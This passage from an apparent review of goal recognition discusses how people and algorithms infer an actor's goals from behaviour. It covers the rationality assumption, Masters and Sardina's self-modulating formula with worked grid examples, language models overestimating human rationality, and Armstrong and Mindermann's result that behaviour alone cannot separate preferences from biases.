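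The last-step model ignores almost the whole path, yet it nearly matches the best model in the first experiment because all four models give similar answers for most of the animations. They differ in a few cases. When an alien had gone round a wall with a gap and its latest steps fitted goals A and B equally well, people still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the last-step model rated them about equal.

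The fitted values of beta are a further reason for caution. The changing-goal model fitted best with a beta of 2.0 in the first experiment and 0.5 in the second, although the aliens took the same paths in both. At 2.0, an action one unit worse than the best one is about a seventh as likely, and at 0.5 about three-fifths as likely. Baker and colleagues suggest that beta dropped because judging in retrospect was harder, or because the new instructions said that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go, which led people to expect erratic aliens. Either way, beta measured something about the onlookers, and a builder who took a recogniser's beta from such ratings would learn little about the actor.

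The researchers had also drawn the paths themselves, so the experiments contain no information about how people move. In their conclusion, they call for comparing people's intuitive models of action with how people actually act.

### Food trucks and sweets

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to actors with false beliefs. In one of its animations, a hungry student leaves the office and can see a Korean food truck. The student walks past it and round a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that the student liked Mexican food best and had wrongly expected a Mexican truck behind the building, even though no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

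The researchers' model assumes that the student plans sensibly given what they believe, and updates those beliefs when they see something new. Across 73 scenarios, its inferences correlated with the average ratings of 16 people at 0.91 for the student's desires and 0.78 for their beliefs. A version that assumed the student always knew where the trucks were reached 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. In a second experiment, 176 people inferred the positions of three food carts they could not see from the path of someone who could, and the full model's correlation was again 0.91. People evidently judge an actor's efficiency by what the actor knows. A recogniser with a single shared model of the world cannot do this.

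Much of the model's match with people's ratings of desires came from differences between seven broad types of scenario, such as whether the student turned back. Within a type, the model's finer predictions about desires did not track the ratings. The researchers also excluded five of the original 78 scenarios because the behaviour in them was inconsistent with a rational agent. That makes sense in a test of how people read rational behaviour, but a system that recognises real people's plans has to cope with such behaviour too.

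*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (2017) studied choices instead of movement. Jern, Lucas and Kemp gave 85 students 47 cards, each showing what somebody had chosen and what else had been on offer. About half the students saw bags of sweets and ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for sweet X. Taking X alone over a bag of four other sweets was strong evidence, while taking a bag of four sweets that included X over a single other sweet was weak evidence, since almost anyone would do that. The other students ranked the same choices with electric shocks in place of sweets, judging how well the person tolerated shock X.

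The model is Boltzmann with beta set to 1, and a bag is worth the sum of its sweets. Bayes' rule turns a choice into an estimate of what each sweet is worth to the chooser. Suppose every sweet is worth either 1 or 2, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so the estimate for X starts at 1.40. If someone chooses a bag with X over a bag with A, the estimate rises to 1.51. If there was also a third bag with B, it rises to 1.56. If someone chooses a bag with both X and A over one with only B, it rises to just 1.45, because the person may have wanted A.

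The model's ranking of the cards correlated with the students' average ranking at 0.98 for sweets and at 0.90 or 0.93 for shocks, depending on how the model compared the choices. Individual students were less consistent about shocks. A rule based on one feature of the choice fitted 21 of the 39 students in that analysis better than the model did, and the best feature varied from student to student.

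The correlation of 0.98 doesn't show how rational the students thought the choosers were, because a model in which people always take the best bag gives nearly the same ranking. Jern and colleagues therefore ran another experiment to separate the two models. Someone who always takes the best option will choose the same way every time, so seeing the choice repeated adds no information. Thirty people judged that it did add information, and their answers went against the strict model in all eight comparisons. Onlookers seem to expect people to be sensitive to value but not to pick the best option every time. As with the aliens, however, the choosers were hypothetical, so there were no real preferences for the students to get right or wrong.

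### Whether people's readings are likely to be accurate

People's readings of others may be accurate at least some of the time. Baker and colleagues point out that moving through space to get food is a very old problem in evolutionary terms. People may have become good at both planning such movements and interpreting them. If so, reading a walker as rational will usually be correct.

They also acknowledge that people could carry the habit over to situations where others do not plan well. They suggest this may be why demonstrations of irrationality are so striking, because we expect better of ourselves and of other people. Choices between gambles provide some direct evidence for this. As Liu and colleagues note, David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich found in 2006 that people predict others will choose in a more risk-neutral way, and so come closer to maximising expected value, than they do themselves.

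The defence is therefore weakest where a builder would most need it. Onlookers' opinions add little for short walks, because energy measurements already support the assumption that people act rationally. When people gamble, onlookers appear to underestimate how far their choices depart from expected value.

### A robot arm with two targets

*Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* (2022) describes an experiment by Inbal Berkovitz and Avi Parush and compares its results with those of several algorithms. Thirty people watched a robot arm move at a fixed speed towards one of two targets equally far from it. They had to press a key for the correct target as quickly as they could, and they could not change their answer. Everyone saw the same 14 trajectories in random order, seven to each target, ranging from a straight line to a wide curve.

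How quickly people answered depended more on the arm's distance from the other target than on the efficiency of its path. If they had judged by efficiency, they should have been quickest on the straight lines and slowest on the widest curves. Instead, for each target, they tended to answer fastest when the arm stayed as far as possible from the other one, which meant the straight line for one target and the least efficient curve in the experiment for the other. They were slowest on trajectories that began in the same way as a trajectory to the other target.

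For the 2022 paper, the researchers recreated the trajectories in a two-dimensional simulation and fed them bit by bit to algorithms based on the rationality assumption. They recorded the point at which each algorithm raised the probability of the correct target above one half and kept it above that level. These points were identical for three of the algorithms, including Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 formula, and accounted for 39% of the variation in people's average response times (a correlation of about 0.63). A fourth algorithm, which scores how easily an onlooker should be able to read a robot's movement, accounted for only 5%, which could easily be chance.

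Even the 39% depended on one of the targets. For the other target, the three algorithms settled on an answer early in every trajectory, while people's response times varied. None of the algorithms tested accounted for how people responded.

These results do not flatly contradict the maze experiments, in which people rated goals without time pressure. A model can give the same answers as people even if different cases are difficult for it. The results also do not show that the algorithms are poor recognisers. For one target, the algorithms settled on the right answer early even on trajectories that made people hesitate, so adjusting them to imitate people would have made them slower to reach it.

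Oddly, people hesitated over a trajectory because it overlapped with another that was not on display. The paper's explanation is priming, meaning that earlier trials shaped what people expected in later ones. Only two of the 14 trajectories were straight, so everyone had seen a curved one by the third trial. People may have remembered the curves and compared each new movement with them, much as a recogniser with a plan library would. An algorithm that combined a library of the trajectories with the rationality assumption accounted for 69% of the variation.

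Priming is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it. If people built up a library during the experiment, overlaps should have slowed them more in later trials and not at all in the first. With 30 people and 14 trajectories, only about two people would have seen any particular trajectory first, which is too few to check. Showing each person a single trajectory would be a better test. People may also have waited until the arm was clearly moving away from one of the targets, which requires no memory of other trajectories. Because the arm was robotic, they may also have expected something different from it than from a human arm.

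If the priming explanation is right, people do not keep the rationality assumption for long. They may start with it when an actor is unfamiliar, then rely on experience instead after seeing a few inefficient movements. A recogniser that always assumes efficiency would then differ from people in a way that the maze experiments were not designed to detect.

### Language models share the habit

Liu and colleagues tested whether language models could predict people's choices and how the models interpreted choices people had already made. The prediction test used gambles from choices13k. When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always taking the higher expected value, while people's own choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's choices was 0.61.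 When the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would choose instead, its answers came closer to what people had chosen.

Step-by-step reasoning was important to this result. When the models answered immediately, their predictions were noisier and matched neither people nor expected value especially well. GPT-4-Turbo's answers fitted best with the idea that it sometimes did not use the probabilities at all.

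To test interpretation, Liu and colleagues asked the models to compare the 47 choices from the experiment with sweets and shocks, two at a time, and built a ranking from the answers. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking correlated with the students' ranking at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks. GPT-4o therefore interpreted choices much as people do, even though it overestimated how rationally people choose. The two tasks are too different to compare 0.97 with 0.61 directly, but good performance on one does not guarantee good performance on the other.

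The study tested models from 2024, and far more capable ones have since replaced them, so its figures may not describe current models. Among the models tested, greater capability did little to correct the error. From the smallest model, Llama-3-8B, to GPT-4o, the correlation with expected value rose from 0.57 to 0.94, while the correlation with people's choices rose only from 0.46 to 0.61. Training on human choices may help more. Liu and colleagues report that in 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz fine-tuned a language model on choices13k and matched the performance of specialised models.

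Number-guessing games provide further evidence. In a typical version, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to reason further ahead should pick a lower number. In *Strategizing with AI* (2025), Iuliia Alekseenko, Dmitry Dagaev and colleagues found that most of the language models they tested picked lower numbers than people had in the same games. This suggests that the models overestimated their human opponents, although they adjusted their choices when the researchers described the opponents as more or less sophisticated.

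### Agreement with people is not a test of accuracy

Human judgements are the right standard for some purposes. If a robot has to move so that people can tell where it is going, its designer needs to know what people will infer, whether or not the inference is logical. A goal recogniser, however, has to find out what the actor wants.

Suppose a cook takes down the stockpot out of habit and then fries some eggs in a pan. After the first action, the recogniser infers soup, and so do ten raters watching a video of the kitchen. They agree perfectly, but they are all wrong. Adding more raters would not expose the mistake if they also assumed that the cook had taken the pot for a reason, and a language model acting as an extra judge might well assume the same. Disagreement is no more informative, because a recogniser will also disagree with raters if it identifies the goal before they do.

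Researchers can tell whether the recogniser was right only by comparing its answer with the cook's true goal. They can establish that goal independently, for example by assigning the cook a dish before the recording starts.

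## What happens when a rationality-based recogniser meets erratic behaviour

A researcher who has assigned a cook a dish can work out afterwards how many steps the cook wasted, but a recogniser does not know the dish. Peeling potatoes wastes effort if the cook is making fried eggs but makes sense if the cook is making boiled potatoes. The closer an actor gets to one goal by a short route, the more wasteful that route looks for all the other goals. A recogniser therefore learns little about whether the actor is behaving rationally by measuring waste against a single candidate goal.

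In *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, Masters and Sardina (2019) use "rational" to mean sensitive to cost and count an optimal plan as fully rational. They looked for a kind of waste that a recogniser can identify without knowing the goal. They expected a good recogniser to become less confident as this waste builds up, until in the extreme case it treats all goals as equally likely. Two well-known formulas do not behave this way, so Masters and Sardina proposed a third. They extended this work in *Expecting the unexpected* (2021).

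### Waste whatever the goal

Suppose the candidate dishes are fried eggs, boiled potatoes and chicken soup, and the cook heats the oven. None of the three needs an oven, so the step is wasted whichever dish the cook has in mind. A cook who gets out the frying pan, peels some potatoes and opens a can of soup also wastes steps whichever dish is intended, because each step helps with only one of them.

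To put this in symbols, let c(g) be the cost of the cheapest plan for goal g, and c(o, g) the cost of the cheapest plan for g that includes the observed actions o. An observed sequence o′ is *strictly less rational* than another sequence o if

c(o′, g) > c(o, g) for every candidate goal g.

The sequence o′ is *uniformly less rational* than o if, in addition, the extra cost c(o′, g) − c(o, g) is the same for every g. Heating the oven is uniformly less rational than having done nothing yet, because it adds the same cost to all three dishes. The sequence with the pan, the potatoes and the can is strictly but probably not uniformly less rational, since peeling potatoes takes more work than fetching a pan.

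Walking in a circle back to the same spot is the simplest uniform case. A zigzag is also uniform if it makes the same progress towards every goal as a straighter path would.

Both definitions depend on the observer's list of goals and the costs the observer assigns to actions. If the list included a roast, heating the oven would no longer be wasteful for every goal.

### Circling and zigzagging

Masters and Sardina tested the formulas on an 11-by-11 grid with three goals. As in Noisy Walk, straight moves cost 1 and diagonal moves √2. The probabilities they report imply that the optimal path costs from the start are about 12.07 to goal 1, 10 to goal 2 and 9.07 to goal 3.

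In the looping example, an agent reaches a cell called v, which lies on a shortest route to goal 1. The cost difference, which is the extra cost of reaching a goal by going through v, is 0 for goal 1, 4.14 for goal 2 and 8.83 for goal 3. The agent then walks a loop that ends back at v and costs 17.66, more than the whole journey to any of the goals. It then walks the loop again.

The loop does not show which goal the agent wants, and it suggests that the agent may not be heading for any of them. Yet with beta at 0.1, the Ramírez–Geffner formula gives goal 1 a probability of 0.420 on the first visit to v, 0.466 on the second, 0.479 on the third and 0.482 on the tenth. With beta at 1, the probability rises from 0.969 to 0.984 after one loop and then barely changes. If the agent circles at its starting point instead, all three goals stay at one third, so circling only strengthens a preference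 that already exists.

In the zigzag example, the agent again goes to v but then veers off through cells w, x, y and z. The table gives the leading goal and its probability at each point under the Ramírez–Geffner formula with beta at 1 and under a formula based on cost ratios, explained below.

| Agent's position | Ramírez–Geffner formula | Ratio formula |
|---|---|---|
| v | Goal 1, 0.969 | Goal 1, 0.452 |
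| w | Goal 3, 0.984 | Goal 3, 0.365 |
| x | Goal 2, 0.605 | Goal 1, 0.371 |
| y | Goal 1, 0.995 | Goal 1, 0.423 |
| z | Goal 3, 0.607 | Goal 1, 0.356 |

At w, a robot using the Ramírez–Geffner formula would assign goal 3 a probability close to 1. About six steps later, it would assign goal 1 an even higher probability.

### How the confidence arises

Normalisation explains the misplaced certainty at w. By then, even the best-fitting goal, goal 3, fits badly. Reaching it through w costs 19.07, more than twice as much as the cheapest route, so its cost difference is 10. The formula's likelihood for goal 3 is therefore 1/(1 + e¹⁰), or about 0.000045, whereas the likelihood for goal 1 at v was 0.5. But the likelihoods for goals 1 and 2 are now smaller still. Dividing the likelihoods by their sum gives goal 3 a probability of 0.984 and removes any sign that the agent's path is a poor way to reach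 any of the goals.

The rise in confidence during the loops has a further cause, the shape of the likelihood itself. Write a for exp(βΔ), where Δ is the leading goal's cost difference, and b for the same quantity for a rival. The likelihoods are 1/(1 + a) and 1/(1 + b), so with equal priors the odds in favour of the leader are

(1 + b) / (1 + a).

A loop adds the same amount to both cost differences, which multiplies a and b by the same factor K. The odds become

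(1 + Kb) / (1 + Ka).

Because b is larger than a, this fraction grows as K grows. The two 1s matter less, so the odds approach b/a. In the looping example with beta at 0.1, a is 1 for goal 1 and b is about 1.51 for goal 2. The odds start at 2.51/2, or about 1.26. One loop makes K about 5.85 and raises the odds to 1.44. Further loops bring them close to 1.51, but never above it.

The argument also applies to behaviour without loops. Masters and Sardina prove that whenever one sequence is uniformly less rational than another, the Ramírez–Geffner formula gives the leading goal a higher probability for the less rational one. The formula has the form 1/(1 + a), called a sigmoid after its S-shaped curve. The 1 in the denominator is there because Ramírez and Geffner required the probabilities of following and avoiding the observed actions to add up to one.

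Without the 1 in the sigmoid's denominator, the likelihood would be proportional to exp(−βΔ), so the factor K would cancel out and the odds would be b/a from the start. With β at 0.1, goal 1 would have a probability of 0.482 on every visit to v. Removing the sigmoid therefore stops confidence from rising during the loops, but does not make it fall.

The rise in the leading goal's odds is also fairly small. If that goal's cost difference starts at zero or more, uniform waste can never double its odds against a rival. *Expecting the unexpected* acknowledges that the strange results may become noticeable only when the actor is highly irrational. The more serious problem for someone building a recogniser is that the formula still gives one goal a high probability when the agent has spent most of its effort going in circles.

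The leading goal changes so abruptly in the zigzag because the ranking doesn't depend on how the agent reached its current location. In navigation, the length of the shortest route to a goal through the observed path is the distance walked so far plus the shortest remaining distance. The distance walked so far is the same for every goal, so it doesn't affect their order. Masters and Sardina prove in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (2019) that the ranking depends only on the agent's starting point and current location. The probabilities also depend only on these two points if the sigmoid is removed and beta is fixed.

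They present this as an advantage. An airport surveillance system could estimate which gate a traveller is heading for from the door they came in by and where they are now, without tracking every detour for coffee or a newspaper. However, the system would rank the likely gates the same way for a traveller who has crossed the terminal six times as for one who walked straight to the same spot, although the first traveller's next move is probably harder to predict.

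The proof uses a simpler cost difference, which subtracts the cost of the lowest-cost plan overall instead of that of the lowest-cost plan that avoids the observed actions. The two versions agree except when the observed actions are optimal for several goals and are the only optimal way to reach one of them. In the earlier example, where the agent first moves up, the simpler version therefore no longer favours the goal straight above.

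### The pull of the most distant goal

The ratio formula comes from Vered, Kaminka and Biham, in *Online Goal Recognition through Mirroring*, a paper from 2016. It replaces the cost difference with

P(g | O) = α × c(g) / c(o, g).

They argued that a cost difference can mislead when routes vary in length, because a detour that is small relative to a long route may still be large in absolute terms. Earlier research had also found that a similar cost ratio agreed with people's judgements of intention.

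The test of the ratio formula used 12 paths through a three-dimensional virtual environment, two to each of six goals. One path in each pair was close to optimal, and the other took a detour that passed near other goals. The ratio formula outperformed a score based on the cost difference on all three measures, including how early the recogniser settled on the correct goal. This suggests that the formula works well when a path contains a single detour. But 12 paths is a small sample, and the rival score was the inverse of the cost difference, not the full Ramírez–Geffner formula.

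If an actor wanders for long enough, the recogniser gives the highest probability to the goal that had the highest optimal cost from the start, a problem that one detour may not reveal. When the wandering adds the same amount k to the cost of every goal, each score becomes c(g) / (c(o, g) + k). If k is large, the denominators are nearly equal, so the scores are almost proportional to c(g). Masters and Sardina prove that, for any two goals with different optimal costs, the one with the higher cost is ranked as more probable once the uniform waste is large enough.

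In the paper's grid, as the agent keeps circling, the probabilities of goals 1, 2 and 3 approach 0.388, 0.321 and 0.291, wherever it circles. After one loop at the starting point, goal 1 has a probability of 0.361, and a second loop raises it to 0.370, although the agent has made no progress towards any goal. At the end of the zigzag, the cost difference is about 3.4 lower for goal 3 than for goal 1, but the ratio formula still ranks goal 1 first.

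The formula also gives low probabilities when behaviour is efficient. At v, the agent is on a shortest route to goal 1, but goal 1 has a probability of only 0.452. A robot that waited for a probability above one half might never act. Masters and Sardina note that a method by Shirin Sohrabi and colleagues has the opposite bias, against distant goals. It penalises missing observations, and an optimal path to a distant goal has more steps the observer has not seen.

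### Lowering beta as waste builds up

The ratio c(g)/c(o, g) is more useful before normalisation. It equals 1 when the observed actions fit an optimal plan for g, and it falls as they become more wasteful. If it is low even for the goal it fits best, the behaviour is inefficient whatever the actor wants. Masters and Sardina therefore define the rationality measure as the highest of the ratios:

RM = max over all candidate goals g of c(g) / c(o, g).

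After one loop at v, the shortest completed journey to goal 1 has length 12.07 + 17.66 = 29.73, so the measure is 12.07/29.73, or about 0.41. Because the measure is a ratio, the same amount of waste lowers it less on longer tasks. Four wasted steps reduce it to 0.71 for a goal ten steps away, but only to 0.96 for a goal a hundred steps away.

The revised formula uses this measure to set beta:

β = RM^γ

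P(g | O) = α × exp(−βΔ) × P(g)

Here Δ is again the goal's cost difference, and gamma (γ) is a positive constant that sets how quickly confidence falls. Beta is 1 while the behaviour is optimal for at least one goal, and it approaches 0 as the waste grows. Masters and Sardina call the formula self-modulating because it adjusts beta without a separate check for strange behaviour. The formula also requires one more cost for each goal, c(g), which a planner can compute before any observations arrive.

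With gamma at 2, as in the paper's examples, one loop gives a beta of 0.406², or about 0.165. The loop adds the same cost for every goal, so that cost cancels out. The relative scores are then 1 for goal 1, exp(−0.165 × 4.14) ≈ 0.505 for goal 2 and exp(−0.165 × 8.83) ≈ 0.233 for goal 3. Dividing 1 by their sum gives goal 1 a probability of 0.575.

| Visit to v | Beta in the revised formula | Goal 1, revised formula | Goal 1, Ramírez–Geffner with beta at 0.1 |
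|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.984 | 0.420 |
| Second | 0.165 | 0.575 | 0.466 |
| Third | 0.065 | 0.430 | 0.479 |
| Tenth | 0.005 | 0.341 | 0.482 |

The paper reports 0.338 for the tenth visit, but calculating it with the paper's own beta gives 0.341. At either value, the formula has almost stopped distinguishing between the goals.

### What the revised formula can and cannot do

With equal priors, the revised formula ranks the goals in the same order as the original, so a test that counts only how often the top-ranked goal is correct would show no improvement. With unequal priors, the order can change, because the probabilities return to the priors as beta approaches zero. For instance, if the cook has eggs most mornings, enough aimless behaviour will put eggs back in first place.

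In the zigzag, the leading goal still changes from 1 to 3 to 2 to 1 to 3, but its probability is now 0.984, 0.628, 0.389, 0.602 and 0.364. A robot with a high enough threshold would therefore avoid acting on contradictory conclusions. If it acts on probabilities above 0.7, it would act only at v. With a threshold of 0.6, it would act on goal 1, then goal 3, then goal 1 again. It would act at v with either threshold, because the agent has not yet wasted any effort there.

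Masters and Sardina also state a theorem that their figures contradict. According to the theorem, the revised formula reduces the gap in probability between any two distinguishable goals whenever behaviour becomes strictly less rational. After the first loop at v, however, the gap between goals 2 and 3 grows from 0.016 to 0.156, because both gain probability from goal 1 but goal 2 gains more. Between x and y in the zigzag, the cost of every goal rises, yet the leading goal's probability increases from 0.389 to 0.602. The proof accounts for the fall in beta, but not for the fact that the differences between the goals' costs can grow at the same time. The weaker claim that uniform waste always reduces the leading goal's probability does hold when the priors are equal.

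The choice of gamma makes a large difference. After one loop, goal 1 has a probability of 0.82 if gamma is 1, 0.58 if it is 2 and 0.37 if it is 4. Masters and Sardina do not say how to choose gamma. Le, Singh and Miller (2021), in *Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents through Planning and Gaze*, used the same formula with gamma at 1. A robot that acts when a goal's probability exceeds 0.7 would act after the loop with Le, Singh and Miller's setting, but not with Masters and Sardina's.

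The unit of cost also matters. Counting seconds instead of steps changes the cost differences but not the rationality measure, which is a ratio. If each unit of cost in the grid takes ten seconds and the observer counts in seconds, goal 1's probability after one loop is 0.999 instead of 0.575. A builder can correct for this by multiplying beta by a constant suited to the unit, but then has to choose two numbers.

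Another difficulty is that the measure can never recover while the observer keeps the whole history, because a new observation cannot lower the cost of the optimal plan containing all the earlier ones. Suppose the agent walks one loop and then goes straight to goal 1. Beta stays at 0.165 all the way, although the agent is now behaving efficiently. Its progress still makes the other goals less likely, but more slowly than if beta had returned to 1. Masters and Sardina leave to future work how to restore confidence when an agent begins to behave efficiently again.

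Missing observations have the opposite effect. c(o, g) is the minimum cost of a plan that includes what the observer saw, so a loop that no camera recorded does not lower the measure. An actor may look perfectly rational only because the observer saw very little.

Taking the highest ratio also brings back some of the bias towards distant goals. At the end of the zigzag, goal 1 has the highest ratio, so the measure of the agent's efficiency is based on the goal that the revised formula ranks least likely. The effect on beta is small here, since the leading goal would have given 0.055 instead of 0.072.

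### One low score, many possible causes

The measure does not show why behaviour is inefficient. Masters and Sardina mention actors who are deceptive, drunk or working with costs the observer did not anticipate. An actor may also hold a false belief or have a goal that is not on the observer's list. All of these can produce the same low score, and becoming less confident is not always the right response.

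When a cook gives up on soup and makes eggs instead, for example, the revised formula lowers beta and spreads probability more evenly between the dishes. A recogniser would do better to ignore the steps towards soup and judge the cook by what they did after the change.

Regular but harmless wasted actions cause a different error. In one test, Elhadad and colleagues used a simulated agent that made pointless half-turns before each action but otherwise followed the shortest path. If turns are penalised, this agent is uniformly less rational than one that follows the same path without them, so the revised formula would give a less confident estimate of its goal. Yet the path is just as informative with the turns as without them. An observer that knew the agent's habit could ignore the turns and keep beta high.

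Masters and Sardina's formula still ranks goals by cost difference, and waste only changes how far apart their probabilities are, so the claim to have "lifted" the rationality assumption is overstated. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* cites their 2019 paper as an example of work that relies on approximate rationality. The two grid examples also do not show whether the lower probabilities are accurate. Testing this would require many recordings of people with known goals. If a probability of 0.575 is well calibrated, about 57.5% of the inferences made with that probability should be correct.

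The formula is more useful as a warning. In *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour* (2026), Masters, Gallagher and colleagues themselves say that goal recognition can flag non-rational behaviour but cannot offer a solution to it. A robot should therefore report the rationality measure separately from the probabilities of each goal. When a cook fills a pot with water, potatoes and soup may be equally likely even though the cook is behaving perfectly efficiently, so the robot only has to wait for the next step. If the two are equally likely because the measure has fallen to 0.1, another erratic step will probably not help, and the robot would do better to ask the cook.

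## Why behaviour alone cannot separate an unusual goal from a poor choice

Someone who says they are dieting buys a slice of cake. They may want cake and have chosen well, or want to be healthy and have bought the cake on impulse. Less plausibly, they may want to avoid cake but reliably do the opposite of what they want.

Suppose an observer gives these explanations prior probabilities of 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. Each one predicts the purchase with certainty, so all three likelihoods are 1 and Bayes' rule leaves the probabilities unchanged. Seeing the person buy cake every day for a year would not change them either, provided that every explanation predicts this too. Yet a helper should act differently depending on which explanation is true.

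| What the person wants | How they choose | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | Well | Telling them which bakery is best |
| Health | On impulse | Suggesting a way home that avoids the bakery |
| No cake | Perversely | Doing the shopping for them |

The cook who heated the oven poses the same problem, because heating an oven is a poor first step in frying eggs but a good one in making a roast.

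### Behaviour as a want and a way of choosing

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, made the problem precise. Their subject is inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers from behaviour what someone is trying to maximise. They describe what a person wants by a reward function R, which gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. A goal in plan recognition is a simple case, with a reward for reaching the goal and a small cost for each step. The person's policy π states what they do in every situation. Between the two stands a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill, habits and biases:

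p(R) = π

The observer sees only the policy π and has to work out both p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the easiest case for the observer, who already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that have never arisen, so further observation cannot help.

Their first result is that some planner connects any reward function to any policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce π whatever it is. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function at all. In terms of probability,

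P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. The observer cannot compute how likely the behaviour is, given a want, without first deciding how likely each way of choosing is.

This is a no-free-lunch result, meaning a proof that no method of inference works without assumptions. It also limits how well anyone can help the person. Suppose cake is worth either 1 or −1 to the person and going without is worth 0. A helper who brings cake may lose 1 compared with the better choice, and so may a helper who brings none. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 0.5 in both cases, and no other strategy can guarantee a smaller loss. In general, a policy's shortfall under R and its shortfall under −R add up to the largest shortfall possible under R, so one of them must be at least half of that.

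A reviewer for NIPS 2018, which accepted the paper, objected that Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved essentially this theorem in 2017. The reviewer considered the paper's second result, about simplicity, more important.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Here that preference favours some absurd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three, which they call degenerate:

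- The person wants nothing, and does what they do regardless.
- The person wants, at each moment, exactly what they then do. The reward is 1 for the action they take and 0 for any other, and they always take the highest immediate reward.
- The person hates, at each moment, exactly what they then do, and always picks the worst action.

All three degenerate pairs fit any behaviour perfectly. To compare their simplicity with that of other explanations, Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A program that produces a planner and a reward function that fit the behaviour needs only one more instruction, applying the planner to the reward function, to produce the policy. It therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each degenerate pair can be produced by the policy's shortest program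 plus a few instructions, so all three are close to the minimum complexity.

An explanation can also be reversed by adding two minus signs. If a planner p and a reward function R fit the behaviour, so do −p and −R, where −p treats any reward function as p treats its negative. The reversed explanation is barely longer, so a preference for simplicity gives nearly the same prior to someone who wants to be healthy but acts on impulse and to someone who wants to be unhealthy and has the opposite failings.

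The true pair is probably longer than the degenerate ones, since it has to reproduce the behaviour and also identify the mistakes and their size. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. The true pair would have to include the size of each such effect. It would also have to settle questions people disagree about. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people sometimes change their minds about which answer to a gambling problem is rational.

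Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture. A NIPS reviewer wanted more support for it in the submitted version, then found their reply convincing. The case against simplicity doesn't depend entirely on this step, because the reversal argument works without any claim about how complicated people are.

Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the degenerate pairs among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex rules out those pairs but allows mixtures of them, such as a model in which a person wants nothing in half of all situations and wants exactly what they do in the rest. Someone could invent a programming language that expresses the true pair in a single character, but they would already need to know the true pair.

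Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observation cannot supply the normative assumptions an observer needs, meaning beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They add that people must share some of these assumptions, because people judge one another's preferences all the time and often agree, but this agreement does not make them right.

The theorem covers every possible planner, including many that do not describe any real person. It shows that an observer must make some assumption, but not whether a modest and plausible one would be enough.

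### Assuming that people are nearly rational

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning and goal recognition usually assume that people choose optimally or nearly so. This assumption rules out the perverse shopper, but not a person whose goal is to act exactly as they do, because that person always does what they want and is therefore perfectly rational.

In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the same difficulty for the Boltzmann model. If the observer sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, the model with beta at 1 reproduces the behaviour exactly. A shopper who buys cake on nine visits out of ten gets a reward of −0.11 for buying it and −2.30 for walking past. These rewards fit the behaviour equally well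 whether or not the shopper regrets every purchase.

The assumption of near-rationality therefore settles the cake example by ruling out the impulsive shopper. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar case. A student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline after several late nights. An observer who allows only for random error cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. The observer could tell by knowing that people usually underestimate how long things take, but that knowledge comes from outside the student's behaviour.

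### Learning the bias from several tasks

Shah and colleagues tried to weaken the assumption by supposing that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, so that a bias visible in one helps explain the others. This is not enough on its own, because someone who maximises R in every task behaves exactly like someone who minimises −R in every task. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks.

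They tested both on simulated agents in grids of 14 by 14 squares. Seven squares in each grid carried a reward or a penalty. There were 12 kinds of agent, including an optimal one, a short-sighted one, an overconfident one and versions that also made random errors. A neural network learned how the agent planned. They scored each method by the percentage of the maximum reward a helper would collect if it planned optimally for the inferred wants. They also measured how well each method predicted the agent's moves after the walls had changed.

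| What the observer assumes | Reward collected, average over all agents | Moves predicted, optimal agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| The agent follows the Boltzmann model | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| One planner, learned from tasks with known wants | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| One planner, learned from a near-optimal starting point | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| One planner, learned with neither aid | 2.6% | 72.4% |

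Both methods of learning the planner did better than either fixed assumption. Without either aid, the inferred goals were almost useless, as one would expect from the theorem.

But the network planned imperfectly, and it lost more from that than it gained by learning the bias. When the agent was optimal, an exact planner that assumed good behaviour collected 98.1%, compared with about 87% for the network trained on known wants. The exact planner also collected between 87% and 99% for the five biased agents that made no random errors, more than either learning method. But it collected only 8.7% when an otherwise optimal agent made random errors, modelled as Boltzmann noise. The researchers suggest that bias did so little harm because an agent that eventually reaches the best square reveals where that square is, and the helper needs to know little else.

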